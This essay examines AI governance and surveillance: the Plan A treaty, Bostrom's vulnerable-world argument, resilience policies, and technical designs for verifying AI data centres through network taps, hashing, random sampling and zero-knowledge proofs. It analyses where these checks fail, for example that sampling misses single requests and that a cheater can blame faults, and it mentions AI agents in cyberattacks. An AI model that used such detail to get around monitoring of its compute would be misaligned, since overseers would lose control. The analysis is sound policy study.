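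Alexander's point about scattered computers is also weaker under this treaty. If a frontier training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest scattered run so far, at 0.1% of that, took 5 × 10²³. That is half the treaty's limit and fifty times its reporting threshold. The organisers would have had to report the run, and a government would have needed some way to notice if they didn't. Lower limits therefore require inspectors to watch smaller organisations. They would also be harder to enforce with factory inspections alone, which would not enforce the treaty's ban on research at all.

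Some people who prefer a shutdown still see Plan A as useful. Nate Soares of MIRI calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, but he doubts that it would work as written. He hopes it would produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a full shutdown. This matters for people who accept Plan A because its rules are relatively light, since some who welcome it hope for stricter ones later.

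### Keeping the controls and dropping the rest

Plan A gives governments a lot of control over chips, then tries to spread that power. Companies would publish their algorithms, and smaller countries would get a share of computing power for joining. Plan A projects that by 2035, about ten AI companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader.

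Alexander admits that a "less-idealistic government" could ban open weights and never require companies to publish their algorithms. The government would then control chips while a few companies kept their methods secret, which is much like the future Howard feared.

Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Washington is especially likely to reject those concessions. If he is right, algorithm sharing is among the first things American negotiators would try to remove.

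China would have a reason to defend this part of the deal, because it would gain much more from seeing American algorithms than from protecting the privacy of American chatbot users, which gains it nothing. But Beijing needs access only for itself, so the two governments could show each other everything and the public nothing. The reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post who wanted security clearances for researchers proposed a similar arrangement, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Governments would have at least as much control as under Plan A, but citizens could no longer check what values companies were putting into the leading models.

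Greenblatt thinks the plan can still work if it is only partly adopted, and that badly implemented versions could develop into better ones. He says its core is verification and very strong transparency. But if governments share research only with each other, the plan loses its public transparency.

Alexander replies more convincingly that most of the plan's drawbacks will probably arrive anyway. He expects governments to restrict chips and open models "for stupid reasons", and the chip export rule of January 2026 already goes a fair way towards Plan A's chip controls. If so, campaigning for the plan mostly adds a chance of getting its publication and sharing requirements too. This argument is persuasive for registration and inspections, which governments are already introducing for other reasons, but less so for the power to halt chips remotely, which wasn't among the January requirements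 he lists.

According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to do the same. This might be easier than starting with a treaty, but the US government would then have its controls in place before any foreign government could demand the rest of the plan in return.

### Losing new open models

Open models give people choices they would lose even if nobody searched their computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosts more than 200,000 that generate text. Under Plan A, people could keep the models they already had, but these would fall further behind the best closed ones every time governments raised the ceiling. A hospital that wanted up-to-date AI and complete control of its records would have to persuade a company to install a private copy.

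Alexander suspects that companies might stop publishing their best models by 2030 anyway. Recent open models cost more than $100 million to train, and if that rises to $10 billion, few companies will want to give the result away. He also expects governments to tolerate open models less as they gain the hacking abilities that worried Washington in Claude Fable.

If he is right, the ban would do little harm or good, because there would be few strong open models left to ban. It would matter for safety only if some company would otherwise have kept publishing strong models, and in that case the people who would have used them would lose something valuable.

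Plan A would instead require open algorithms. A company could keep its weights secret but would have to publish the research behind them, so that any company with similar computing power could build a comparable model. Vitalik Buterin praises the plan for being friendlier to open source than he expected of such proposals, and the requirement would make it harder for one government or company to control the output of every AI system. But published research doesn't help someone who wants to use AI privately and has no data centre.

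Even the protection against censorship might be weaker than the authors hope. Alexander notes that foreign companies usually comply when the US government orders them to block American users. Some people could get around a block with a VPN, software that makes them appear to be in another country. He worries that only technically skilled people would manage this, though he adds that only they could use open models anyway, so perhaps nobody would be worse off. But people without technical skills can use open models too, because one competent technician can set up a model for a whole hospital, including nurses who don't know how it works.

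## The view that unrestricted AI brings more surveillance, and the case for resilience instead

Matthew Barnett used the "freedom tag" to show where a long ban on AI might lead. The tag comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which raises nearly the opposite worry. Bostrom asks what would happen if people kept inventing things and one invention let almost anybody destroy a city. He thinks governments would then have to watch everyone. If he is right, people who dislike surveillance have a reason to keep such a technology from spreading, and some supporters of AI restrictions make a similar argument.

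### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb using one turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks us to suppose the bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed, because any bright physics student could have rediscovered the method. Governments would have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and paid informants, and they would still have lost cities to extortionists, fanatics and people who only wanted to see what would happen.

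His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

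A technology can threaten civilisation even if people can't make it in a kitchen. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb, but that civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same five people could use that year to make a germ that kills billions.

He considers four ways out, and a society that rejects all of them has to live with the risk. The first is to stop developing technology. He thinks a general halt is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he would give up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. The second is to change human motives, but he estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether ruining civilisation with a given invention would take one such person or many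 thousands. The other two are policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt and global governance strong enough to make every state do its part.

He uses the freedom tags to illustrate such policing. He calculates that if the system's cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP, and he thinks it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. The $140 is an assumed future price, so the calculation shows that the tags could become affordable but not when.

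Bostrom also argues that it might be too late to start building a surveillance system once the danger appears, because building one takes years. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how to kill millions with it. The system would therefore have to exist already, perhaps on standby. He admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. He adds that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone afraid to say anything unusual, and he leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he counted a worldwide surveillance dystopia that nobody could overthrow as an existential risk in its own right.

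### Replies to Bostrom

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but the absolute number could still be large. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment, and one in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide.

The number of people who would destroy civilisation may also depend on how governments behave. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of them, so a surveillance state might create some of the people it was built to catch. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade.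 But this main illustration is fictional, and Bostrom's estimate suggests the effect on the total risk would be small. If halving the number of such people lowers the risk by 5 or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by roughly the same amount.

Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments know which lines of research to leave alone. He compares this to a good mechanic, who can find the faulty part of a car without monitoring all the others. A good map would let governments restrict a few technologies instead of watching everybody. AI is hard to map in advance, though, because developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it.

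Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to treating a risk as if it were a threat. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, while a risk is a set of conditions that might make some future harm possible, and such conditions never quite go away. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but the same powers against a risk have no natural end. Hobson and Corry think this is how Bostrom arrives at "pervasive planetary surveillance". They also fear that a global security elite would decide what humanity needs protection from. This is a good argument against keeping a surveillance system on standby for an invention nobody has made, but it is less helpful to a government that has just learned that the invention exists.

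*Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that a remedy does more harm than good. This danger applies to AI restrictions as much as to freedom tags.

The scientist Michael Nielsen is more sympathetic to surveillance. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he calls Bostrom's solution extreme, but is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with what they know. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the typical citizen. He asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would catch catastrophic plots and leave everyone's liberties intact. He is encouraged that existing systems have so little outside oversight, because that leaves plenty of room for improvement. So far, provably beneficial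 surveillance is only a research question. The companies' good record also comes partly from the courts and elections of the countries they operate in, which a design can't supply.

Critics also sometimes read Bostrom's claim too broadly. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that he calls mass surveillance necessary in a specific case, where a germ is so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. Even then, vaccines and protective equipment might reduce the deaths enough to make the surveillance unnecessary. Bostrom allows for this, saying that a period of vulnerability ends once people can afford adequate protection.

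### Keeping dangerous AI from spreading

Bostrom mentions AI only briefly. In a footnote he describes a race to build superintelligence, in which a leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or fall behind someone more reckless. He puts this in a different category from the easy bomb because the danger comes from a few powerful organisations. Spying on ordinary citizens would do little to prevent it. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance might even worsen conflicts between states. So his argument for watching everyone applies to AI only if AI lets small groups do enormous damage, for example by helping them make a pathogen.

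Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) raise this danger, among others, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want governments to keep AI that people could use as a weapon away from terrorists and small rogue states. Governments would track high-end chips and stop smuggling, and companies would guard their models' weights against theft. Companies would also detect and block malicious requests, much as firms that make DNA to order refuse to produce known pathogens. Tracking chips and guarding weights would affect few people outside the industry. But to block malicious requests, a person or program has to look at what users ask, so even a strategy of limiting the spread of AI involves some user monitoring.

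Hendrycks and colleagues expect the leading countries to deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, which means spying on those projects. They don't propose to slow these countries down. They also warn that AI-driven surveillance might make possible an "unshakable totalitarian regime", so their strategy is evidence that people can worry about AI tyranny and favour controls on AI at the same time.

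Limiting the spread of a technology can also give people time to build defences. Bostrom notes that a dangerous new technology may be hard to use at first and require special equipment. During that period, screening the staff of a few laboratories could significantly reduce the risk. The situation is similar when only AI companies have a model that can do something dangerous. But open models catch up within months, so without a restriction there is little time to prepare.

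Extra time reduces surveillance only if people use it to build defences. Suppose a restriction delays the spread of a dangerous capability by five years. If by then hospitals have better vaccines and software companies have fixed their worst flaws, the capability may arrive without causing a disaster, and governments will have less reason to watch people. If nobody has built defences, governments will face the same choice between surveillance and the risk of disaster five years later, when cameras will be cheaper.

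In the comments on 1a3orn's *AI 2040*, a Plan A author asked whether surveillance would be any milder under the AI Futures Project's less cooperative plans, B, C and D. The author expected it to be worse, because Plan A would spread frontier AI more widely and open its training and regulation to the public. The author conceded that Plan S alone could seriously be called less frightening.

It is a fair question, and 1a3orn's answer to another commenter partly supports the group. 1a3orn put the chance that people could still run open models on their own machines throughout a period of very rapid AI progress at "pretty low", and predicted that governments would ban open weights much too early. So one of Plan A's sharpest critics also expects people to lose a good deal of privacy without the plan, though 1a3orn didn't see this as a reason to stop fighting.

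But the author's reasons mostly concern who can build AI and who can inspect the training. They are less relevant to who can read customers' messages, which Plan A's taps would make easier for governments to access than they are now. A country could have ten competing AI companies, all with published training methods, and still have a government that reads everybody's questions.

An exchange in the same comments undercuts the case for one of the plan's stricter rules. A commenter expected terrorists to engineer pandemics if governments allowed new open-weight models. One of the plan's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought "maybe that's OK", because the defences the scenario describes for the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes for long enough. If defences can do that, they could replace some of the restrictions as well as some of the surveillance.

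### The cyberattacks of 2026

Hacking is a useful test of these arguments because attackers already have capable AI. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. Security teams had originally built it to test their own defences. The NCSC said the software had become cheap to use because of "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a company's AI without permission.

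No company can cut off a hacker who has downloaded an open model, which supports the case for restricting such models. But attackers can also get access to closed models through resellers, and the company then sees only an account that belongs to the reseller or to someone whose details the reseller has stolen. If governments banned new open models, more attackers would presumably turn to resellers, and AI companies would come under pressure to check their customers' identities more thoroughly. Restricting developers could then lead to much more monitoring of users.

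The November report gives less support to the idea that AI has already become anything like Bostrom's easy bomb. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so organisations that neglected basic security escaped harm less often. Good security practice would have prevented most of what the agency had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase hackers' speed and scale without fundamentally changing their goals.

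A week later the agency sounded more worried in its 1 December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies reported in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI. The testers hadn't planted a flaw for the models to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", which suggests that November's reassurance about old weaknesses may not last. The agency had warned in an earlier announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

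On 1 December the agency still advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours, neither of which requires watching the public. A government has much less reason to look for every possible attacker when the organisations under attack can protect themselves. Cyberattacks are therefore a better argument for spending on security than for freedom tags or a compute cap.

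Biology might be different, because a company can install a software fix in an afternoon, but a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even when everything goes well. Someone who worries mainly about engineered diseases can accept everything the NCSC said about hackers and still want to restrict models that help people make pathogens.

### When watching people becomes cheap

AI could also bring surveillance without any disaster to justify it. Governments have long been able to collect far more recordings and messages than their staff could review. AI can transcribe calls, match faces and flag whatever an official asks for. As Ball described, American agencies already buy commercial data in bulk, and AI would let them learn much more from it. Bostrom thinks a society might drift towards total monitoring simply because monitoring keeps getting easier and more convenient.

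Restricting future AI would do little about the surveillance that existing AI makes possible. Governments already have models that can transcribe a call or pick a face out of a crowd, and a cap on training compute would leave those models running. More capable models could make surveillance worse, for example by following thousands of political activists at once and predicting what each would do next. So a restriction might prevent some future surveillance, but rules on what governments may do with AI would address the problem much more directly.

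In 2026, Anthropic fought with the US government because it wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, write that the government responded by taking or threatening action to shut the company out of the defence industry's supply chains and to force it to change its model. They think the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for use against foreign adversaries and in wartime emergencies to punish a company for taking a legal position in a negotiation.

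The dispute shows that an AI company can obstruct government surveillance, at least until the government pushes it aside. But companies are an unreliable obstacle, because a government can find a less scrupulous supplier or download an open model and run it without a company that could refuse. Open weights therefore help citizens keep their questions private, but also let officials spy on them without asking anyone's permission.

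Supporters of restriction should also find the dispute awkward. Winter and Bullock point out that these are "exactly the kinds of actions" people might want a government to take in an emergency. If a model turned out to be able to design a plague, most people would want officials to be able to change it or keep it out of use without a long court case. But the same power would let officials punish a company for refusing to help with surveillance. For this reason, Winter and Bullock did not propose a general expansion of emergency powers.

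They suggest instead that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Experts would develop tests of how reliably a model refuses, and legislators would bar officials from using models that score badly. This could make a secret and illegal surveillance programme harder to run, because officials would need both staff and software that would carry out illegal orders. But a model that refused every illegal order would still help officials search commercial data that they may legally buy, so the proposal would protect privacy only as far as the law does.

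### Strengthening society's defences

Governments might monitor people to enforce restrictions on AI, but they might also do so because AI is unrestricted, so it makes sense to look for ways of reducing the danger that need neither kind of monitoring. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over policies that limit who may have powerful models. They expect AI to change the world about as electricity did, over decades, as people and organisations slowly learn to use it. They argue that limiting access is hard to enforce and concentrates power in the few organisations that keep it, and that there may be no backup if one of those organisations fails.

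They give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether it is for an advertisement or a fraud. The email provider can check where the message came from and where its links lead, and the bank can ask for a second proof of identity before it moves any money. These defences work no matter who wrote the email or which model they used, so nobody has to control the model. However, the provider's program does have to scan the email, which people have mostly stopped noticing.

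Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan extended the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

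Slow organisations can weaken the case for resilience as well as support it. A hospital may take years to replace its old computers, while a criminal can use a new hacking tool without anyone's approval. The NCSC's November report describes how attackers adopted AI within weeks while many organisations still hadn't fixed old weaknesses. If attackers adopt AI much faster than defenders, a restriction that gives defenders a few more years could be part of a resilience policy instead of an alternative to it.

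Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for that possibility without restricting much now. They assume that AI might bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what the dangers will be. They oppose a ban on AI research or a licensing system modelled on drug approval. Instead, they want governments to spend almost unlimited money on learning about AI and hiring people who understand it, so that officials can act competently if they ever need to. They would accept a 95% chance that the money spent on a given measure is wasted.

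Winter and Bullock's reasoning about time is close to Bostrom's. All three say that a government needs years to build the capacity to respond and can't wait until the danger is obvious. But Bostrom is thinking of equipment for stopping individuals, and Winter and Bullock mainly of expert staff and good information about a handful of companies. If the new capacity turned out not to be needed, their approach would leave a government with some underused experts, while Bostrom's would leave it with everyone wearing a camera around their neck.

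Critics worry that a government with more regulators will find more things to regulate. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also argue that a well-informed government is likely to be less heavy-handed in an emergency. That seems plausible for a problem with a specific remedy, such as a company's poorly protected model weights. But if the information shows a real danger with no specific remedy, a well-informed government might well impose stricter rules than an ignorant one would.

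### The monitoring that resilience needs

Resilience also requires monitoring, though much of it applies to companies. Winter and Bullock would have AI developers publish their safety policies, report more sensitive information to the government and eventually let independent auditors check both. An earlier American proposal would have asked about five companies to send the government the equivalent of one email every few months. Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who report dangers, which lets a government learn of problems without placing inspectors in every office.

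Incident reports can reveal more about users. If an AI model deletes a company's files by mistake, the developer can report what went wrong without naming any customers. If someone uses the model to plan an attack, the most useful report would include what they typed and perhaps who they were. A rule could require developers to report the method of misuse and leave identities to the police, who can get a warrant. Other developers would still learn most of what they need to know. If developers had to report every suspicious conversation, a rule meant to monitor them would become a way to monitor their users.

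Screening DNA orders affects only people who buy DNA, nearly all of them scientists, and doesn't require knowing what they asked a chatbot. Laboratories order stretches of DNA from specialised firms, which can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and refuse the dangerous ones. Checking who the customer is also helps. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored firms make all the DNA, and laboratories would not own machines that make it. Someone who objects to government control of AI chips might object to that too, but it would involve far fewer people than a check on everyone who uses AI.

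A firm that screens for known pathogens may miss a new one that an AI model helped design, and a laboratory with its own machine can avoid the firms altogether. Preventing that second problem means building the screening into the machines or tracking who owns them. Either would be easier than tracking the users of AI models, as long as the machines remain specialised laboratory equipment.

Some protective measures do cover the whole population. Bostrom lists better monitoring of disease outbreaks among the technologies worth promoting. Testing sewage, for example, covers everyone connected to the sewer but shows only that a disease is present in a district, not who has it. Hardly anyone would call this kind of population monitoring oppressive. Tracing each infected person's contacts is much more intrusive, because health officials must learn where people went and whom they met. A country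 that detects an outbreak early needs less contact tracing.

Computer security also requires monitoring. To notice an intruder working at machine speed, a company has to record what happens on its network, including what its employees do there. Banks that can no longer trust a voice on the telephone will ask for more proof of identity, and websites flooded with AI-written messages may ask visitors to prove they are human. Depending on how companies design them, these checks could record the online activity of nearly everyone, so defending against AI could itself lead to broad monitoring. Checks that confirm someone is human without revealing their identity would avoid most of this.

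A resilience policy can add more monitoring in total than a compute cap enforced only in a few hundred data centres. It is attractive because countries can adopt its measures separately. A country can refuse identity checks on websites and still screen DNA orders, whereas a compute cap fails if inspectors can't enter the largest data centres.

Resilience is also risky because the defences might fail. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If a society relied on its defences and then suffered a disaster on that scale, it would probably accept far more surveillance than anyone now proposes for enforcing limits on AI.

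## What inspectors of AI data centres would be able to see

Inspectors could enforce a limit on AI training in a few hundred data centres without monitoring the public, as long as they could check compliance without reading what people write to AI. 1a3orn thinks Plan A fails this test because its monitoring equipment would let governments access almost everything people do with AI. Verification engineers have designs that would give an inspector from a rival country only strings of digits and short reports on whether the operator had kept to the limit. These designs keep a company's data from a foreign government, while 1a3orn also worries about what people's own governments could do with it, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

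*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could check each other's data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and could use hardware they already have to check compliance with some kinds of agreement. One scheme it describes would need special-purpose monitoring devices in data centres and a separate data centre, already inspected by both sides, to run checks without revealing the data.

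### Checking traffic without reading it

Naci Cankaya of MIRI describes a design of this kind in detail in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The design is meant for two hostile states that have the world's best hackers and expect each other to cheat. The equipment would fit existing data centres. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to point out mistakes, so some details will probably change.

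Data enters and leaves a group of AI servers as light in optical fibres. A splitter on each fibre would send a copy of the light to a network tap, a simple device that can't run new software and doesn't interpret what it receives. The copy is only useful if it is complete, so inspectors would also make sure that the servers had no other outside connections. Cameras or guards would record who entered the building and which machines they touched, so this part of the scheme would involve much closer monitoring of technicians than of AI users.

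The tap would then turn each stretch of data into a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of digits. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work out the data from its fingerprint unless the data is short enough to guess. The operator would keep the data and the inspector would get only the fingerprints, which wouldn't show whether the data was a poem or a medical record. But if the operator later altered the data, its fingerprint would no longer match the one the inspector held.

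Later, the inspector would pick some of the fingerprints at random and ask the operator for the matching data. Suppose one in every thousand jobs in a data centre breaks the rule, and the inspector checks 5,000 out of a billion jobs each day. The chance that all 5,000 comply is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%, so the inspector would almost certainly catch the operator on the first day. The sample would include only one job in 200,000. Someone who sent twenty messages a day could expect a computer to check one of them about every 27 years. Cankaya expects a real system to check millions of jobs a day, so it would check each user's messages more often.

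By the same arithmetic, sampling would almost never catch a single forbidden request. If one user in that billion asked for help with a pathogen, the inspector would have a one in 200,000 chance of checking the request, so a government that wanted to catch every dangerous request would have to check them all. Sampling can catch illegal training because training takes an enormous amount of work, and any piece of that work might reveal it.

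States can deter each other from cheating with imperfect checks. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who say that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A government that breaks a treaty while pretending to honour it has to avoid detection every time, because a single successful inspection would expose it.

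The operator would put the sampled data into computers in a sealed room inside its own building. The computers would repeat the calculation, using the model that the operator said it had used, and compare the result with the record. The room would send out a report in a format that both sides had agreed on, such as a yes or no. The data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because each would bring its own and the machines would check each other's results. Both sides would inspect only simple parts without software, such as the splitters and the one-way cables.

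Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because AI software often adds up numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that it can prevent this with about a 5% loss of speed. Getting the same consistency from every model and every software update in a country's data centres would take much more work.

A mismatch might also come from a faulty chip. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of investigations, each requiring more disclosure than the last, to establish whether there was an error or a violation. Without such an agreement, a cheater could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or a treaty could collapse over a bug. But these investigations might also lead to a person reading somebody's messages, since investigators who can't explain a mismatch from the report will want to see the data. A treaty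 could let the operator's own staff look first, or require them to remove names.

### How training differs from answering questions

The sealed computers also need some way to detect training. A model's weights stay fixed when it answers a question, so anyone with the weights and the program can reproduce the answer from the input text. One published estimate puts a million tokens of input (words or pieces of words) at about 2 megabytes, roughly the size of a phone photo.

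Training on a trillion tokens, which is 30 to 100 times smaller than the first stage of training for a modern model, would involve about 2 terabytes of text. It would take about a million times as much text and computation as an ordinary answer. Even a single step of training depends on the model's current weights and a record of how the training has been adjusting them, which together take up some 10 to 20 terabytes for a large open model like Kimi K3.

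Inspectors could therefore limit the data and computation each job may use, setting the limit well above what the longest legitimate conversation needs. A large training run would exceed the limit by so much that inspectors could detect it without knowing what the text was about.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tests a simpler method than copying the traffic, which is to use a device that limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. This would slow training a great deal, because chips constantly send each other corrections to the weights during training. It would have little effect on chatbots, because chips that answer questions mostly need to take in and send out text. If a model has a trillion weights and each correction takes one byte, sending a full set of corrections would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, compared with about a second on a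 normal training network.

The device would need to measure only how much data was passing. The researchers report that, in experiments on AI chips, limits on data flow did distinguish training from ordinary use. That is encouraging for privacy, but the experiments don't show how much the limits would slow a frontier training run spread over thousands of machines. Services that generate video would also need higher limits than those that generate text, which would make their ordinary use harder to distinguish from training.

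These methods work best if companies finish training a model before they sell it. *AI 2040* quotes an episode from Plan A, set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job from small amounts of data. American regulators want to ban it, and after the two presidents threaten and yell at each other, both countries do. If they had allowed it, a customer's conversations could have changed the model, and inspectors might have wanted to know what it was learning from them. Governments that rely on simple checks would have a reason to ban AI systems that don't fit those checks. Such a ban would deprive people of a useful product but spare them some monitoring.

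### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind their back, sometimes swaps them, then shows them to you again and asks whether they were swapped. If you were only guessing, the chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million, so twenty right answers should convince your friend, who still won't know which ball is red.

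The operator of a data centre could use a proof of this kind to show that an answer came from an approved model while keeping the weights and the user's message secret. Nobody would need to re-run the message in a sealed room. Cankaya treats these proofs as a "plan B" to adopt if they become practical.

These proofs aren't practical yet for the largest models. In one small experiment, producing the proof took over a million times as long as the calculation itself. Random sampling helps, because a data centre that set aside 0.1% of its computing power could still prove the calculation behind about one token in a billion. But the proof may also have to cover the model's work on all the earlier text in a conversation, which could multiply the computation needed by another 10,000. Researchers disagree about whether this extra work is avoidable. Existing systems also only handle models with up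 to about 13 billion weights, and programming mistakes have sometimes let false proofs pass.

Better proofs would reduce what inspectors have to see, but somebody would still choose what to prove, and that choice would affect users' privacy. A proof that a data centre ran only approved models reveals nothing about its users, but police could also use a proof to learn that a particular user had written about a planned protest, even if nobody read the message.

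### Checks built into the chip

Governments could instead rely on monitoring built into the chips, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists several proposals. One is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can confirm which program it is running. Others would add a small component to monitor data moving between the processor and its memory, or enclose the chip in a tamper-proof case.

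Self-reporting by AI chips would be convenient, but China and the United States have little reason to trust reports from each other's chips. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices. New AI chips also take years to design and manufacture, whereas Cankaya wants equipment that governments could install within weeks or months.

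Privacy depends heavily on where the monitor goes. A tap stays in the data centre where inspectors put it, but a self-reporting chip might end up in a university or a hospital, which the government would otherwise have no reason to inspect. A monitor next to the chip's memory would also be close to any patient records that passed through that memory. The monitor might send out only the name of the program, but the hospital would have to trust that it sent nothing else and that a later update wouldn't change this.

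The expert who compared AI chips with uranium doubted that any technical method could pick out only the risky computations. The newer work on traffic suggests this was too pessimistic about large training runs. But it doesn't help much with dangerous uses of a finished model, because a request for help making a plague can take as much computing as one for help making a vaccine.

### What engineers have built

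Hash functions and optical splitters are ordinary products. The network taps are still prototypes, with versions from Ulyssean in 2025 and the hardware firm Amodo Design in 2026. *Fides*, an open-source project, offers software for testing a tap that fingerprints traffic. Amodo's progress report, as summarised by *Fides*, divides the work that Plan A's approach needs into 17 areas. Amodo rated only four as active and six as not started, and said others were not on track.

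One unfinished part is wiping the machines' memory so that nothing unapproved stays on them between checks. In Amodo's first test, wiping a single rack of servers took about 24 hours, which is far too slow to do often in a busy data centre. The sealed room that two hostile governments would both trust and the jointly inspected data centre are still only designs. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government and industry jointly build a fully verifiable data centre and laboratories for testing the hardware.

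Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. By rough estimates, taps at the outer boundary of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's total cost, and taps on the much busier connections inside would cost about 0.2 to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million at the boundary and $20 million to $150 million inside. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would probably accept a cost below 10%, though below 1% would be better.

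The estimates for taps inside the building are less certain because nobody has settled the design. Cankaya says in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers still need to find out whether the light will be strong enough after a splitter divides it, and whether factories could make enough taps in time. He recommends starting with a demonstration in a data centre that only runs finished models.

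Scott Alexander's estimate of another year or two looks optimistic compared with Amodo's progress report. He mentions in *Introducing Plan A* that he recently recommended grants to organisations working on the technology. His estimate might be right if they get much more money and staff. But a treaty signed in a hurry after a frightening accident would probably have to start without the sealed rooms. Frightened governments might well then let inspectors look at records directly rather than accept weaker checks.

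A stricter treaty could require less equipment to verify. If governments banned all large-scale AI research, as in Plan S, they could check the ban largely by counting chips and visiting buildings, without digitally monitoring the work inside. Plan A would require closer inspection because it would allow some research and forbid the rest.

### Rules about what people do with AI

Cankaya doesn't think counting operations is enough. He gives examples of rules that the United States and China might want, such as allowing only approved models and keeping a model's written reasoning understandable to people. Another rule would forbid certain uses, including fraud, secret influence campaigns and helping unapproved people with biological or nuclear weapons. An inspector can't check that rule by measuring how much data a customer sent.

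He therefore wants taps to capture enough evidence to identify every run of a model, including its input and output text. The software that screens this evidence should be easy to change when the rules change, without new hardware. Inspectors could also apply new software to old records, possibly with AI agents doing the inspecting. This makes sense for arms control, since a cheater would have to fool both today's software and whatever software inspectors had five years later.

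The equipment is a privacy concern because a government could install it to look for unapproved models and later use it to look for opinions it disapproves of, including in messages people sent before the rules changed. This would require a new program and permission to run it, but no new cables.

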